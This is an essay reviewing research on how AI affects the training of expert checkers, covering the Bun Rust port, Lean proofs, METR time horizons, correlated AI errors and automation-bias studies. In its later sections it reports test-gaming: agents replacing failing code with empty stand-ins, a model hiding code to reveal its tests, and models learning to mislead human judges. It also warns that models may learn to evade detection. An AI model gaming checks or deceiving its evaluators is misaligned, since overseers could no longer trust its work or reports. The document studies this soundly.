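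Rousse and Scapini give a fuller version of the argument in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (2026). Rousse is a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, and Scapini works at Anchorsite AI. They think a trainee could see far more cases than a traditional apprenticeship offered, because an AI can generate more examples, simulate scenarios and set up practice.

Their main example is a client of one of the authors. Maya, an accountant at a restaurant chain, had three months to build a live revenue analysis in Power BI, a data-visualisation program she had never used. At first she pasted in code from ChatGPT, and it failed. She made progress when she began asking for the steps instead of the finished product and testing the results against her own Excel reports. She noticed when ChatGPT returned figures for a whole fiscal year instead of the days she had asked about.

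Maya knew roughly what the figures should be because she had worked in restaurant accounting for fifteen years. A new graduate without that experience might have accepted the wrong ones. Maya also got stuck on how to structure her data until a controller in Mexico City, whom she knew from a WhatsApp group, explained his approach. Rousse and Scapini accept that AI-led training needs regular contact with a human mentor or a group of peers, so their proposal would reduce the demand on seniors' time without removing it. A junior who learns from the same model she will later check may also learn its mistakes as facts.

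Ide doubts that lessons of any kind can convey tacit knowledge. In his account, people gain it by working with experts or through their own discoveries, not from standardised instruction. But an AI's comments on a junior's own draft are hardly standardised, and people can acquire some kinds of judgement from records. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) gives the example of historians, who learn from decisions made centuries ago. They reconstruct what people knew at the time, try to resist hindsight, and compare cases. A bank could train juniors on its old loan files in the same way, hiding each outcome until they had decided whether to lend.

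The idea that training will adapt is plausible, but so far there is little evidence for it. *The Capability Transfer* cites an experiment in which students performed just as well without help after using an AI tutor that withheld solutions, but adds that nobody has tested whether this works for tacit skills, where feedback is slow and ambiguous.

### Practising on the AI's mistakes

If the future job is checking AI work, trainees could perhaps practise that from the start. Rousse and Scapini call their version "AI-calibrated apprenticeship". A novice accountant would compare AI output with examples known to be right, hear from an expert why a particular answer was good or bad, and practise working out what had gone wrong. She would not need to do every reconciliation by hand. Employers would keep shared libraries of AI failures for trainees to work through.

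The main attraction of training people on AI work with known errors is fast feedback. Suppose a trainer gives a trainee twenty AI-written memos, knowing that five contain an error. The trainee flags six memos, and three of those are wrong. Within the hour she can learn that she missed two errors and doubted three sound memos. In ordinary work, an error she missed might come to light years later or never.

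Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India*, sketch a career built on this idea. They work mainly at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, and their example is outsourced customer support, where voice AI increasingly handles the calls that beginners used to take, such as password resets and questions about orders. Their career ladder has five jobs:

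1. Tier-1 voice agent
2. Escalation specialist
3. Quality evaluator
4. AI conversation designer
5. Operations supervisor

The idea is that the entry-level job becomes supervising and correcting the AI, so the novice practises on its output instead of on customers' calls. Ravindran and colleagues do not describe the jobs in detail, but practitioners told them that voice AI does badly when a customer raises several issues in one call or switches between Tamil and English. Novices might practise on recordings of such calls. Suppose a customer complains in both languages about a bill and a faulty product, and the AI deals only with the bill. The novice would have to notice the second complaint, look up what the company owes the customer, and explain how the AI should have replied. Later, as a conversation designer, she could change how it handles such calls.

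However, she would not handle the ordinary calls. An agent who has taken a thousand of them knows how a normal call goes and can hear when something is wrong. An escalation specialist starts with the calls the AI could not resolve, which are likely to be the hardest. She also won't see a call in which the AI confidently gives the wrong refund date and the customer hangs up satisfied. A quality evaluator could find that mistake by sampling finished calls, but only if she knew the refund rules or thought to look them up.

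One remedy is to let novices take some ordinary calls themselves. *The Capability Transfer* proposes a general version, "frontier apprenticeship", in which juniors do a share of the work unaided and the firm accepts some loss of quality. This might be fairly cheap in a call centre. Ravindran and colleagues collected industry estimates of ₹8–20 a minute for a human agent in India and ₹4–9 for managed voice AI. At those rates, 100 hours of practice calls would cost at most about ₹96,000 (roughly $1,100) more than leaving them to the AI, before counting supervisors' time and any customers lost. The same practice would cost a law firm far more, because a mistake there can lose a case.

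The ladder is only an illustration, and Ravindran and colleagues leave open whether firms will build it or just hire fewer juniors. If one evaluator can sample the work of many AI agents, the ladder will also have fewer places than the call centre did.

A more basic limit of training on known errors is that somebody has to find the errors first. A library of invented book titles would have prepared a trainee for the mistakes in Deloitte's report on the welfare system. It would be less useful against a newer model that cites a real book for a claim that isn't in it. Rousse and Scapini concede that novices still need "enough first-order training", meaning practice at the work itself, but they do not say how much is enough. If a few months is enough, training on known errors produces checkers much faster than the old apprenticeship did, but if novices need five years, the profession still has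 to provide most of that apprenticeship.

Practice at checking may also fail to teach responsibility, because trainees who only check an AI's work don't have to explain their own mistakes to a client. Rousse and Scapini say that AI cannot teach people to care about results, own up to mistakes or rebuild a client's trust, so they want novices to have limited assignments with real consequences.

### Who gains from a better-trained expert

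All of this training costs money, even if AI makes it cheaper. Somebody might still pay for it if AI raises the value of an expert faster than it raises the skill a novice needs to be useful. Rayo describes a race between these two effects, and this is the hopeful outcome. Juniors would then start on more skilled work and keep learning for longer.

However, a firm that pays for training may not get the gain, because rivals can poach the people it trains. Suppose a firm spends $200,000 training a lawyer who would have produced $300,000 a year before AI and now produces $500,000. The extra $200,000 would cover the training cost in a year if the firm kept it, but rivals with the same AI will also offer her close to $500,000, so the increase goes to her. To recover its money, the firm needs her to stay for less than she could earn elsewhere. If she accepts $50,000 a year less, the firm recovers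 its cost in four years. Some people stay for less because they like their colleagues or because rivals can't tell how good they are, but the more a lawyer's value rises, the more reason rivals have to find out how good she is.

If the lawyer gets most of the gain, she has good reason to pay for her own training. Rayo suggests that trainees could repay a firm by accepting lower pay for an extended period after training, or that governments could provide grants or loans. The first option requires an enforceable promise, which novices in his model cannot make. Cravath gave his best lawyers a reason to stay by offering the prospect of partnership, but a firm can offer that only to a few people and only if its partnerships are worth having.

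Rayo prefers to improve education, so that graduates start work already able to do more than the AI can alone. He wants universities to teach general principles that apply to many kinds of work, which he thinks would also help people judge AI output. Soundararajan cites US research that gives this some support. It found that specialised skills earn a wage premium almost only when workers also have strong general skills such as communication and critical thinking. The research doesn't show that a degree alone can make someone a useful checker, and a degree can't do that if Ide is right about tacit knowledge.

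Soundararajan also urges employers to keep giving work to juniors even when AI would do it faster, because otherwise there will be nobody to hand over to. This is sound advice for a profession as a whole, but a single firm can do better by ignoring it and hiring people its rivals have trained. Appeals to employers are therefore the weakest part of the case for adaptation. American law solved the problem by making newcomers attend law school and pass an examination before they could practise. Students bore much of the cost, and no firm could save money by skipping that stage. Medicine and accountancy can set similar conditions, such as a period of unaided work before anyone may sign off AI output. Software companies and consulting firms mostly hire people who need no licence, so nobody can impose such a rule on them.

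## The case that machines will do the checking

Machines already do much of the checking in software, where no licensing body can make firms train juniors. A test suite can run thousands of checks on a programmer's work in minutes. Some people expect automated checking to spread to other fields, and think AI will improve fast enough for this to happen before a shortage of experts does much harm.

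### Easier to check than to do

Many answers are easier to check than to find. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,633 may take 24 divisions, but checking that 89 and 97 are correct takes one multiplication. Finding the right court case for a legal argument can take a day, while confirming that the case exists takes a minute. When checking is easier, people or programs that could never have produced the work may still be able to check it.

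The asymmetry also affects what AI is good at, because developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers and works best when a program can check them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits this method with the gains in coding and mathematics, and says it is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. AI agents therefore tend to be strongest in the fields where machines can also check their work.

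Some claims are as hard to check as to make. A checker can show that a contract is faulty by finding one bad clause, but to confirm that nothing is missing, they have to know everything that should be in it.

### The Bun port

Bun is a program for running and packaging JavaScript code, with over 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many kinds of memory error. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude worked at once on 535,496 lines of code for 11 days. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he has an interest in Claude looking good.

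Nobody could have read a million new lines carefully in that time. Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, points out that because the tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, they could also check the new version. Two other copies of Claude reviewed every change. They saw only the changed code, not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume it was wrong. In one case, a reviewer found that code that had compiled and looked plausible would free memory while another part of the program still needed it.

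When every test passed on all six platforms, Sumner knew that the new Bun worked in the cases the tests covered, but not whether they covered enough. The rewrite had introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Two AI reviewers and a million checks missed a fault in a line that looks almost the same in Zig and Rust. In Zig the line always runs, but Rust drops it from the version that users receive, so the feature worked for developers and broke for some users.

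Sumner put most of his effort into supervising the process. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate Zig's patterns, then tried the method on three files before applying it to the other 1,445. When he asked for code that compiled, the agents replaced some failing functions with empty stand-ins, which followed the instruction but defeated its purpose. He told the reviewers to reject such workarounds. Before accepting the new version, he confirmed by hand that the tests were really running. He had written the first version of Bun himself, so in this case one expert used machines to do the work of several.

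The port was also unusually easy to specify, because the old program defined what the new one should do. Someone who asks an agent for a new product or a policy review has no such standard.

### The Lean proofs

Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, allows a stricter check than a test suite because its software accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules of logic. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026, presents ten results from a model that was unreleased at the time. Each result solves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing problem. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI released a 249-page manuscript together with Lean versions of all ten proofs. None of the Lean proofs contains "sorry", the keyword that lets an author leave a gap in a proof.

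Six months earlier, OpenAI had published its attempts at ten other research problems and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that their correctness was "hard to establish without expert review". A complete Lean proof removes most of that difficulty, because nobody has to follow the argument to know that it is valid.

However, Lean checks only that a proof proves the statement in the file, not that the statement is the one mathematicians care about. For example, the twin prime conjecture, which is still unproven, says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. If someone wrote "by at most 2" instead, a prime paired with itself would count, and the statement would follow from Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would accept a proof of that statement. A mathematician would spot this slip at once, but a slip in a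 long chain of technical definitions could be much harder to see.

Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock* notes that people helped to translate the proofs into Lean, and that experts still need to judge the translation and how new and relevant each result is. Mathematicians also want to understand why a result is true. Axiom, a start-up whose system writes proofs, pairs each Lean proof with a human-readable version, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). But to confirm that a result is correct, an expert now has to read only the statements and definitions, not the whole manuscript.

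The proofs are better evidence that the theorems are true than that the model can reliably prove theorems. OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each problem, but as Willison (2026) observed, it did not say how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. Most professions also have nothing like Lean, so there is no formal language in which to prove, for example, that a consultant's advice is sound.

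### AI progress and the time it takes to train a specialist

Where no such check exists yet, the argument depends on how fast AI improves. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it would be expected to complete half the time. The length is the time a human expert would need. METR (2026) gave three doubling times in January, depending on where the trend starts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the average relevant experience of the people who supply the human times at about five years. If a specialist takes that long to train, the horizon would grow as follows in the meantime:

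| Start of trend | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | about 600 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | about 16,000 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | about 1.5 million times |

The best model in METR's January table, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of 5.3 hours. Even on the slowest trend, that would grow to more than a year and a half of full-time work. A graduate who starts training now might qualify just as AI becomes able to do the checking she trained for. The fastest trend would give a horizon of about 4,000 working years, which mainly shows that the trend can't sensibly be extended that far.

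Progress alone does not close the gap, because the work that needs checking also gets longer and harder. AI's ability to find errors would have to improve faster than its own errors become harder to find, and the time horizon does not measure that.

The horizon is also hard to measure. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable on the task set it was using in May 2026. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in that set had measured human times, and the rest had estimates. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR does not regard any of these figures as robust. In one task the model hid code in its submissions to reveal the tests it would face, which is a concern for anyone who plans to rely on automatic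 tests.

Results also vary by field. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight than for software. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring an argument is close to what a checker does when judging whether a report is plausible.

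AI also does worse on real work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview at the same success rate was 4 hours. Part of this gap arises because a task's length is the time a person needs to finish it, and staff who know a project are much faster than METR's outsiders would be. But Naam also finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents can complete grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

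A success rate that doubles in seven months is still fast next to a five-year training, and some evidence suggests that progress is speeding up. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR estimated in November that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily test this estimate. The speed argument is probably right about the direction, but a profession that stopped training people because of it would be taking a risk, since nobody can say when machines will be able to do the checking.

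### What a second checker adds

An automatic checker does not have to be perfect if an organisation can afford several. Suppose an agent's reports contain 1,000 errors, and each of two AI checkers misses 20% of them. The first checker leaves 200. If their misses are independent, the second misses 20% of those 200, leaving 40, or 4% of the original errors. A third independent checker with the same miss rate would leave 8. But if both checkers miss exactly the same errors, all 200 remain. If the second misses half of what the first missed, 100 remain.

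A company that tests each checker separately will find a 20% miss rate in all three cases, so it has to test them together. It also has to allow for false alarms. If each checker wrongly flags 5% of sound passages, two independent checkers will together flag almost 10%, and somebody has to review those passages.

AI checkers will probably miss the same errors as each other, because developers train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods. A misconception that is common online can end up in all of them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so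 did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Adding a second checker may therefore help less as models become more accurate.

Kim and colleagues then used some models to mark the others. Each marker gave weaker models too much credit because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself. Some of the agreement may come from mistakes in the official answers, which would make models look wrong together when they were right. The 60% figure also leaves out questions that only one model got wrong, where a second checker helps.

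In a more direct test, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, where 1 would mean that their errors rose and fell together exactly. The correlation among human forecasters is usually 0.1 to 0.3, although that range comes from other research on other questions.

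These results are stronger evidence against majority votes than against layered review. At least one of the 15 models had the right answer on 98.4% of the Colombian questions. If a firm sent every disagreement to a lawyer instead of taking a vote, at most 1.6% of the questions could get past her because all the models gave the same wrong answer. But she might have many disagreements to read. Combining checks that fail for different reasons takes less work. Sumner's compiler and tests could catch errors that another copy of Claude would have repeated, because they were not subject to Claude's misconceptions.

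### Who checks the checker

Somebody has to decide whether an automatic checker is good enough, and that seems to take the same expertise the checker replaces. Catalini, Hui and Wu, who expect AI systems to share blind spots, make this point central to their argument that there will be a shortage.

The best reply is that judging the checkers may take very few experts. Suppose a small team of experienced auditors plants 500 errors in old files and an AI checker finds 480. Its miss rate on such errors is about 4%, give or take 2 percentage points. This test might take the auditors a few weeks, whether the checker goes on to read ten thousand files or ten million. A profession might then need dozens of people who can judge the checkers instead of the thousands it once needed to check the work. It could afford to pay them well, and AI tools might help less experienced people do part of the job,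 an approach researchers have tried in experiments.

As with training on known errors, auditors can only plant errors they have thought of. They would have to repeat the test whenever the agent or the checker changed. Agents might also learn to get past the checker. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour, but warned that if a later model appeared to misbehave much less, it could have learned to evade detection. METR still relies on people for its own tests. Language models and keyword searches flag attempts that look like cheating, staff look for others by hand, and several people review the flagged attempts before METR settles the scores.

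A profession that needed only a few dozen expert checkers would still have to train many more people to find them, or choose them before anyone could tell who had good judgement. Cravath could choose his partners from many recruits because the others did useful work in the meantime.

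## Who catches AI errors: experiments with experts and novices

A shortage of experts would matter less if novices could catch an AI's mistakes almost as well. Researchers can test this by showing the same wrong answer to people with different amounts of training. Most direct tests come from medicine, where a photograph or scan can be paired with a confirmed diagnosis and a doctor's experience is easy to count in years.

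### Skin disease

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions from photographs, with and without help from an AI. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

The lay people had the simpler task of deciding whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was wrong about two of them. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and how confident it was. Others also saw a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced it, a set of similar photographs, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023.

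Lay people were right about 70% of the time on their own and 76% with the AI. The table shows how their accuracy changed, in percentage points.

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanation helped people most when the AI was right and harmed them most when it was wrong. Because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong, people who read the explanations still gained nearly 8 points overall. On these figures, an AI with written explanations would start to harm lay people if its accuracy fell below about 61%, compared with about 63% for an AI that gave only its answer. The explanations therefore made people follow the AI more often, but hardly improved their judgment of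 when to follow it.

The explanations rarely described anything that was not in the picture. In one case the AI called a harmless mole a melanoma, and the explanation was that its two halves did not match. Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, but some harmless moles are asymmetric too, and a lay person has not seen enough of them to know how much asymmetry is normal.

The physicians had to name up to three possible diseases for each photograph, which is much harder than choosing between two. They put the right disease first only 11.5% of the time on their own and about a third of the time with the AI. Wrong suggestions barely changed their accuracy, whichever kind of explanation came with the suggestions. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* calls their expertise a firewall. Xu, who led the study, says there that an expert can test an explanation against what they already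 know, whereas someone with less experience may treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

That account is sensible, but the numbers support it less than they seem to. Someone who is right 11.5% of the time has little accuracy to lose. The physicians also passed over a lot of good advice, since the AI was right in about four-fifths of cases and they put the right disease first in only a third. Some may have resisted the AI's errors because they were reluctant to follow it at all. The physicians were more willing to list its suggestion second or third, and their three answers included the right disease about 60% of the time.

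A better comparison comes from 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians. The students relied on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Xu and colleagues call people "deferential" if they got some answers right when the AI was right but none when it was wrong. Allowing for other differences, students were about 7 percentage points more likely than physicians to be deferential. Knowing less about skin disease made a difference of about the same size.

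However, this measure partly reflects how good people are at the task. Each participant saw only two or three wrong suggestions, so someone could miss them all even while ignoring the AI. A lay person who ignored the AI and was right 60% of the time would have a 16% chance of missing both of its errors, compared with 4% for one who was right 80% of the time. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the most deferential people were also the weakest on their own, but this measure would produce some of that pattern even if skill and deference were unrelated.

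The students were less resistant to AI errors than the physicians. The lay people did not do the same task, so the study cannot show how the students compare with lay people.

Half the participants in each group made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and the other half saw the AI's first. The two halves were about equally accurate. More people were deferential when they saw the AI's answer first, but among lay people the difference was 8 percentage points, which could have been chance. Among physicians who read written explanations, it was 19 percentage points, but that is only about four people, because the 153 physicians were split across eight versions of the experiment. The published abstract, listed in Stanford University's *All Publications*, says only that seeing the AI's diagnosis first "may" anchor people to it more strongly.

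### The same images, read by people with different experience

In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed the same 21 photographs of children's eardrums to 259 medical students and primary care doctors in Sweden. The participants had to say whether each eardrum was normal, had fluid behind it or was acutely infected. They then saw the photographs again with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The researchers had made up the suggestions, 18 of them right and three wrong. The table gives accuracy on the three photographs with wrong suggestions.

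| Group | Alone | With the wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% |
| Doctors, up to 5 years' experience | 40% | 24% |
| Doctors, 6–10 years | 42% | 27% |
| Doctors, 11 years or more | 56% | 36% |

After seeing the wrong suggestion, the most experienced doctors were right twice as often as the students, mostly because they had been much more accurate on their own. Their accuracy fell by 20 points, slightly more than any other group's. Proportionally, they lost less than the students, about a third of their accuracy compared with about half. These figures come from only three photographs, so one unusual eardrum could have affected them a lot.

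Hedman and colleagues also counted how often people changed their minds. Participants who were initially right switched to a wrong answer 54% of the time when the AI disagreed with them. Those who were initially wrong switched to the right answer 51% of the time when the AI was right. The photographs with wrong suggestions were harder than the others, which may have made people less sure of themselves, but the results give little sign that they could tell good advice from bad.

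Experience made more difference in a small study of brain scans. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers who looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, with and without an AI's markings. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. For moderately experienced readers the figure fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each percentage comes from only 30 ratings.

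The best-known earlier result is less favorable to experts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. In the main part of the experiment, 12 of the 40 suggestions that supposedly came from an AI were wrong.

| Radiologists | Accuracy with a right suggestion | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion |
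|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to be right, but even they were wrong more often than not. A hospital that looked only at cases with correct suggestions might therefore conclude that experience hardly mattered. Dratsch and colleagues concluded that "all radiologists, regardless of expertise, can be subject to automation bias" (quoted in Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*).

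The right and wrong suggestions came with different mammograms, so part of the gap may reflect differences in how hard the images were to read. Radiologists were also marked wrong for choosing a neighbouring category on the scale, though that error may not have changed what happened to the patient. The 60-point drop among inexperienced readers is too large for these factors to explain most of it, but the figures do not measure how often cancers were missed.

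People become warier of an AI that is often wrong. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers with an AI that was right on only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations. Both groups said they trusted it less by the end. Someone might work with a more accurate AI for months before seeing a reason to doubt it.

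### Doctors who had studied AI's weaknesses

A hospital might try to protect its doctors from AI errors by teaching them how AI goes wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. In the summer of 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT-4o recommendation for each. Half the doctors could see the real recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six.

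Doctors with the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for the quality of their diagnostic reasoning, and their first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time. Doctors with the flawed recommendations scored 73.3%, and their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time. Those averages cover all six cases, but the flawed recommendations had errors in only three. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the doctors with flawed recommendations were right about 62% of the time on the cases with errors. They therefore rejected or never used many of the wrong recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

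The trial shows that bad advice led to worse diagnoses than good advice did, which is not quite the same as automation bias. It had no comparison group working without AI. If doctors working alone would have been right 60% of the time on the flawed cases, the wrong recommendations did no harm, and the gap between the groups came from good advice helping the other group. A doctor who looks up a dose in a misprinted textbook also does worse than one with a correct copy, but few people would call that bias towards textbooks. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) therefore treats trials without the comparison needed for their conclusions only as a source of hypotheses.

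The trial shows that doctors still had a substantial problem after 20 hours of instruction. It does not show that the course was useless, because both groups had taken it and untrained doctors might have done worse.

Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and fail to use correct AI answers. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for doctors without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors with access evidently left many of GPT-4's right answers unused, and a good checker has to recognise right answers as well as wrong ones.

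### Noticing an error and acting on it

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested whether people with teaching experience could catch an AI's mistakes in judging educational videos. Twelve of them scored 12 videos on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing, using a scale from 1 to 5. They then saw an AI's score and reasoning for each quality, said how far they agreed with it, and could change their own score. In 26 places, the researchers had replaced the AI's score with one wrong by at least two points. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that some scores were deliberately false.

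The experts disagreed with 44% of the false scores. They caught 29% of those off by two points and 55% of those off by four. They also disagreed with 10% of the AI's sound scores. If an AI made 50 errors in 1,000 items, checkers with these rates would catch 22 of them and raise 95 false alarms, so more than four in five of their objections would be mistaken. An organisation that had to investigate every objection might soon lose patience with its checkers.

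Experts scored the videos before seeing the AI's scores, and they changed only 21% of their own scores after seeing a false one from the AI. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that experts often recognise a problem without acting on it. But an expert who had scored a video correctly and disagreed with the AI had no reason to change their score. When experts did revise a score after seeing a planted error, about one revision in six moved it towards the false score.

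The experiment is also a weaker test of domain expertise than its design suggests, because the researchers left out errors that people could not recognise from the video itself. One error that did require domain knowledge was in a biology video, which put the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI detected it, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct. They were experienced teachers but not necessarily biologists, and one said that they did not know enough to judge.

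*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* gives clearer evidence that people can see the right answer and still follow the AI. Trainee radiologists classified breast images and recommended what to do next, sometimes with a wrong AI risk estimate in front of them. In 19.4% of the cases where they had classified the image correctly, they changed their recommendation to fit the AI's estimate. Testing only whether they could read an image would have missed this, because they had the knowledge but did not trust it when making recommendations.

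### Consultants, programmers, lawyers and scientists

Outside medicine, experiments have more often compared professionals with and without AI than experts with novices. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. One task was a business problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong because the spreadsheet figures suggested an answer that interview notes showed to be mistaken. About 84% of consultants without AI solved it, compared with 70% of those given only GPT-4 and 60% of those also given a short introduction to using it.

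Unlike the trial in Pakistan, this experiment included people who worked without AI, so it shows that AI made professionals worse at something they could otherwise do. The lower score after the introduction is a reason not to treat skill with AI tools as a substitute for domain expertise, although the session was brief. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a current model might well solve the same problem. Testing whether consultants check its work any better would then require a harder problem.

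In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry et al., 2023), 47 people worked on programming tasks in which security mattered. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Running the program would not have corrected that belief, since insecure code often runs well.

For lawyers, the evidence comes mostly from court cases. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief in *Mata v. Avianca* that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer who did the research had about 30 years' experience, but not in the area of federal law the case involved. He asked ChatGPT whether the decisions were real, and it said they were. The opposing lawyers could not find them. Cases like this show that experienced lawyers can miss invented citations, but not how often,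 because nobody counts the briefs in which a lawyer caught the mistake in time.

In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), 13 scientists judged AI answers about their own papers, which makes them some of the most knowledgeable checkers in any study. One asked how engineers had tested an array of microphones before putting it into use. The AI's answer gave a place, a year and the number of microphones that had failed. A developer of the AI system noted that the answer lacked detail and left out important information, but only the scientist could say what was missing and why it mattered. The answer had left out the main test, from which most of the lessons about the array had come. The scientist also saw that it had got the order of events wrong.

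Even these scientists overlooked some errors, especially subtle fabrications and faulty citations, until Martin-Boyle and colleagues gave them a list of error types to look for. Such errors are often the easiest to check against an outside standard. People who know a subject well may read for the argument and pay less attention to the footnotes.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to judge whole research projects. They gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. These researchers had already worked on the same questions, so their review came close to checking the results by redoing the work. Two papers are too few to estimate a failure rate, and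 because no novices judged the same results, we don't know whether anyone with less expertise would have accepted them.

### Answers trained to win approval

A model's training may also affect how easy its errors are to see. Developers have often trained language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. An answer can score highly because it is right or because it looks right to the people judging it.

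Wen and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a language model with human feedback makes its wrong answers more convincing, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge each of the model's answers, from before and after the training, to questions about a long passage and to programming problems. The training did not make the model better at the tasks, but the judges became more likely to approve its answers. They accepted wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often on the reading questions and 18 points more often on the programming problems. After the training, some of the programs were harder to read, or passed the simple tests a person might try but failed the rest.

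This result is now best treated as a warning of a possible problem. The models were small even for 2024. Researchers who later reviewed the code argued that bugs had made the training unrealistic and easy for the model to exploit, and they did not find the effect when they fixed the bugs in one of the experiments. Developers now often use a program to judge a model's work, but the model can still try to pass the program's checks instead of doing the task, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it cheated in METR's tests.

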